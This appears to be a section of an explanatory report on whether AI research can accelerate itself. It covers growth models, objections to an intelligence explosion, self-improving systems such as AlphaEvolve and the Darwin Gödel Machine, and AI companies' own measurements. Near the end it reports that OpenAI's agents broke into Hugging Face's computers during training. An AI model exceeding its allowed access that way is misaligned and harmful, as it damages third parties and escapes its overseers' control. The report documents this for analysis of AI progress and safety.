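### Getting more from the same experiments

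AI researchers might work around a shortage of chips by testing ideas on smaller models, which Whitfill and Wu include as a multiplier. If a test at one-thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same compute is enough for 1,000 times as many tests. A fixed multiplier raises the starting speed but does not remove the cap. To remove it, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests.

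The historical evidence gives some support to both sides. About half of the improvements Barnett studied could have been discovered with very little compute, but the most valuable ones in Gundlach and colleagues' study gain their advantage with scale. To recognise such an improvement from small tests, an AI researcher would need a good theory of why it works better at larger scale, or enough intermediate tests to see the trend.

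Better judgement about which experiments to run would also help. If one idea in 20 works and better researchers raise that to one in five, the same chips yield four times as many discoveries. The gain could reach at most 20-fold, if every experiment succeeded. Any further gain would require larger discoveries from each experiment.

In the basic model, all the hardware runs AI researchers, but a real laboratory has to divide its chips between running them, testing their ideas and training their successors. More efficient software lets the same number of AI researchers run on fewer chips, which leaves more for testing and training.

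Ho and Whitfill argue that past data and simple models cannot settle the matter, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, the paper also suggests surveying managers on how much faster they think their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

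### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that AI progress could keep accelerating for long, whatever the starting conditions. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easiest fish first and the rest take longer and longer. Using AI researchers does not help, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. Even a modest decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

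That argument is correct but incomplete, and the growth model already includes it. Ideas become harder to find at a compounding rate, but the number of AI researchers compounds too. The outcome depends on which compounds faster, and r measures this.

One of Thorstad's own examples shows that ideas can become much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, so chip makers needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep doubling the number of transistors every two years. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times while the transistor count doubled about 21 times, which gives r ≈ 5. This did not lead to an explosion because the chips were not doing the research and each new generation needed more expensive factories. Self-improving AI software would do the research itself, but it may face a constraint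 similar to the factories if its experiments need ever more compute.

His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process is sped up until it takes no time and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow tenth might be waiting for a training run to finish or making a judgement that AI systems are bad at.

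Thorstad also denies that doubling a computer's resources doubles its intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. In the model, a software intelligence explosion means explosive growth in efficiency, most of which could be used to run more AI researchers rather than smarter ones.

Thorstad is especially critical of David Chalmers's premise that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers supported it with the example of the computer pioneer Alan Turing, whose greater intelligence let him design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. The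 estimates of r have the same limitation. They cover only the past few years or decades, so they are weak evidence about the tenth doubling after AI takes over the research.

### More researchers and better researchers

In the basic model, enough poor researchers are equal to a good one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His October 2026 paper therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI does on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

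Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. For example, AI might do 90% of research tasks, with unlimited computing power for them. If no task can make up for another, research effort can then rise at most tenfold, which is Thorstad's limit. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli assumes between tasks, it can rise about 370-fold, because a laboratory can partly compensate for slow human work by doing more of the automated tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more tasks.

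Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to extra compute.

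The resulting return is 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, as in the table of estimates. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from each input's plausible range, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability condition held, so slow efficiency gains prevented the explosion. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

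The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together, so the disagreement over past algorithmic progress is central to any forecast. But the calculation leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. It also leaves out AI researchers with better judgement than any human, which could have the opposite effect.

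### How strong the loop was in 2026

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists took a different approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. Two of them work at METR, and METR (2026) explains that they wanted to know whether AI capabilities are likely to accelerate. They did not assume that AI already does all the research. They asked how much a small improvement in today's systems speeds up the work on the next ones, and they multiplied three quantities:

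1. How much research raises efficiency, which is r.
2. How much higher efficiency raises capability.
3. How much higher capability raises research effort.

If the product exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in hardware or staff.

They set r at 1 because they estimated that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. In past data, a 1% increase in training compute is associated with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index, and they assumed that a 1% gain in efficiency has the same effect. This makes the second quantity 6.5 in their units. The third must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

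Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models to see how close companies are to that figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

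The conclusion depends on r. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a rate their paper also lists, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But the engineers' fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points is 2–4% per point, below both thresholds. Research also speeds up less than the engineers do when part of the work is waiting for experiments.

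The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from doing little research work to doing a good deal of it. The figure at the end of that period could be much higher, so the average is a poor guide to the next few years.

Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. Suppose two parts of a training process each take half the compute and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part infinitely efficient would only halve the total compute. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding and progress slows again.

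They expect AI to be most useful where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making a program run faster, and less useful where it takes many, as in choosing a new network design. AI might therefore become extremely good at the measurable parts of its own development without becoming much better at other work. A lack of suitable training data could have the same effect, particularly if most past progress came from better data.

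If the stock of hardware can grow, progress can accelerate with a weaker software loop, because the money that better AI brings in also pays for more chips and data. In the economists' model, progress accelerates when the combined strength of the software and economic loops exceeds 1. With the estimate of 9%, the software loop contributes about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

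## What AI systems that work on AI have achieved so far

Programs that improve AI software already exist, and their results give some evidence of how strongly AI research can feed back on itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most ambitious design, which is also one of the oldest. It is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will help.

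### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine, which takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, runs two programs side by side. One works on the machine's task and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms, or statements it takes as true. These describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and a formula for how well it does over its lifetime, called its utility. Computing time counts as a cost. The search has three steps:

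1. The searcher runs a short program that writes a candidate change to the code and a proof about that change.
2. It checks whether the proof ends in the theorem that making the change now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it does, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself. Otherwise, it tries another program.

The option of leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the theorem also shows that making the change is better than waiting for a different one. The machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating either value.

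Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some changes that would help. In practice, the time needed to find a proof is a bigger obstacle. The search divides its time among programs according to their length. A program of l instructions, each chosen from K possibilities, gets about 1/K^l of the time. If K is 16 and the right program has 20 instructions and runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about 16^20 × 1,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 steps, or 17 years at LineShine's Linpack speed if each step counts as one FLOP.

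Every extra instruction makes the search 16 times as long. The 445,000-fold growth in supercomputer speed since 2000 would therefore extend the search by fewer than five instructions. Schmidhuber saw that the machine would need to start with useful theorems so that it would not have to prove everything from scratch, but he did not specify which ones.

Modern AI adds another difficulty, because nobody knows how to prove what a change to a language model's software will do. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a code-testing tool, which can confuse an AI programmer if it was designed for a different setup, even though it might seem certain to help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version of Schmidhuber's idea was out of reach until language models could write and run code. The systems that followed tested each change instead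 of relying on proof.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves programs by trial and error, using the company's Gemini models to suggest changes. A person first marks the parts of a program that the system may change and supplies a second program that scores the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The models read earlier attempts with their scores and propose new edits. AlphaEvolve runs each new version and stores the promising ones for use in later prompts.

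The search needs thousands of suggestions from the models, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions. This makes it practical to spend around 100 compute-hours testing each one. At that rate, testing 2,000 suggestions would occupy 1,000 chips for more than eight days. For some mathematical problems, each test takes only seconds, so the compute for a search depends mostly on how much is needed to check an answer.

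Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and a follow-up, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), report these gains inside Google:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing power recovered |
| A matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini | Routine 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
| FlashAttention, a routine used in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |
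| Rules for what to keep in fast memory | Two days' work instead of months |

All four are improvements to software on existing machines. The scheduling gain is worth far more than a search is likely to cost. On a fleet of a million H100-equivalents, 0.7% is 7,000 chips, which would cost about $245 million at the rate paid for Colossus. At $3 per chip-hour, renting chips for the eight-day search above would cost at most $600,000.

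The training gain is small compared with ordinary algorithmic progress. If efficiency triples every year, matching that rate would take about 109 separate gains of 1% each year. If making this routine 23% faster shortened training by 1%, the routine takes up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that.

AlphaEvolve forms a feedback loop, since it helped speed up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. Novikov and colleagues also found that it works better with better models. But cutting training time by 1% makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train and hardly any more capable. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because optimising a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

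Gains can be much larger in code that experts have not already optimised. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Google also uses AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next AI chips. Improvements to chip designs won't increase computing power until factories make the chips, so they belong to the slower hardware loop.

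People still have to choose the score that AlphaEvolve optimises, and a bad choice can waste the whole search, however many chips are available. Finding a good score can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints of their problems and finding goals that led the system to valid solutions.

The method does not require Google's resources. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, and reports good results at low cost with models that anyone can download. The developers did not run AlphaEvolve under the same conditions, so the comparison is rough. The results are also weak evidence about problems in which each test requires training a large model.

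### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve usually works on other programs, but the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, rewrites its own code. It is a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The agent can change these tools and how it uses them, but not the language model itself.

Each round produces one new agent:

1. The program chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
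2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and suggests a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more.

The strongest agents then take a longer test. Weaker agents also stay in the archive, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

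After 80 rounds, the agents' score on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix bugs in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, their score on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and required large payments to use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing alone would take 4,800 attempts if 80 agents each attempted 60 tasks. Still, the gain came entirely from software around an existing model, without any new training.

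Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one improvement helped with the next. In a control experiment, the original, unimproved agent made all the changes. Scores rose in the early rounds but soon levelled off, much like those of Yampolskiy's optimising compiler. The full system kept improving for longer. This is direct evidence that the gains built on each other, although it does not show that they accelerated.

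The archive was also important, because when the researchers kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. People wrote the rules for managing the archive, and the system could not change them.

With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The better tools apparently let the model use abilities it already had. If so, the model limits how far this kind of self-improvement can go. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, so progress in the models soon overtook the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains from better tools.

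Zhang and colleagues would like later versions of their system to rewrite their own training programs and produce new models. They left this out because training takes so much computing power. They tried 80 sets of tools in two weeks, but training 80 large models would be a project for one of the biggest AI companies.

Later systems changed some of the parts that the 2025 design had kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. An agent with a high score may have poor descendants, and testing each of them takes compute, so choosing better parents could yield more improvement from the same hardware. Another later system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a task.

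Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes further because it can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, this ability led to gains in several fields. The ability also brings the design closer to what Yampolskiy meant by recursive self-improvement.

### Anthropic's measurements

AI companies measure how much their own models contribute to research. These figures need some caution, because the companies benefit from making their models look capable and outsiders cannot check most of the data. Anthropic has reported the following changes:

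| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of a small training program | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

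In the first test, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude made it 52 times as fast, but Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program was.

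If the whole 52-fold gain came from using the chip better, the original program was using less than 2% of the chip's speed. A large training run that already uses 35% of its chips' speed could become at most 2.9 times as fast in this way. Each new Claude model also starts from the same slow program, so the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold measures progress between models and does not show whether one optimisation makes the next easier.

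The last measure in the table comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on the pace of AI development. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. The measure tracks who does the work, not how fast research advances. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without shortening the company's wait for experimental results.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement, using 129 moments at which a person had taken an unproductive direction. Claude was shown the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared this suggestion with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the person had made a good choice, it rated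 the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching mistakes without yet having better judgement than the researchers in general.

### Open-ended research

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents carried out a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

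People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed all the experiments. The search was cheap, at $22.50 per agent-hour, and ran on existing machines. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Gundlach and colleagues' work gives reason to expect this difficulty, since small experiments can be a poor guide to what works at large scale. Testing every promising idea on a full-size model would cost far more than $18,000.

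An independent test gave a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the projects, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

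Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may be strict when judging someone else's answer to their own question. But the contrast with Anthropic's experiment makes sense, because Anthropic's agents could try ideas until a score went up, whereas research without such a score requires judgement about which findings are convincing. More chips would let agents produce more results like those Kirgis and colleagues' judges rejected, but wouldn't necessarily make the results better.

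### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures the work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed approach adds as much to the total as a day spent on a successful one.

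The agents also still need help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and people decided which questions to study and which results to pursue.

OpenAI says that its agents' success rates on real research tasks generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads the company's chart of these results as flat. Small changes are hard to interpret because an AI program judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Researchers may also have given the agents harder problems as the models improved, which could hide some progress. Naam's reading is still a useful check on the much steeper curves from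 standard benchmarks, because researchers wanted these tasks done.

These agents also use computing power. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use was spending over $600 a day on inference, and the heaviest tenth were spending over $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. OpenAI's actual costs are probably lower, but the chips that run its agents cannot train models or test ideas at the same time.

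### Whether research as a whole has sped up

The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 Anthropic employees compared their output using the company's Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without AI. Fourfold was the median answer, and Anthropic expects the real gain to be somewhat lower. The company also says it has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress.

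These results are compatible if experiments limit research. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive while compute for experiments stays the same. If the two inputs have equal weights, research effort rises 1.6-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and twofold with an elasticity of 1. If productivity instead rises 1.4- to 2-fold, the range from METR's survey, research effort rises only 1.2- to 1.4-fold. The lack of a twofold acceleration could therefore reflect a shortage of compute, exaggerated productivity estimates, or both.

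Human attention can also be the bottleneck. Using AI, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People could not review the code fast enough, so Anthropic gave some of the work to an AI reviewer, which eased the bottleneck without extra chips for experiments. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

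OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown significantly, so the increase is not clear evidence that agents speed up research. The company says compute is one of the limits on its progress and expects it to matter more as other limits ease.

A change in OpenAI's security rules is better evidence of how much its researchers want more chips. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

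The researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. If a lack of ideas or staff had been the main limit, more of the chips would probably have stood idle. But the figures don't show how valuable the replacement experiments were, and a company that has already paid for its chips has good reason to use them even for less promising work.

Safety concerns may also limit the pace. OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns by AI companies and mandatory safety rules while the company described its progress towards automated research.
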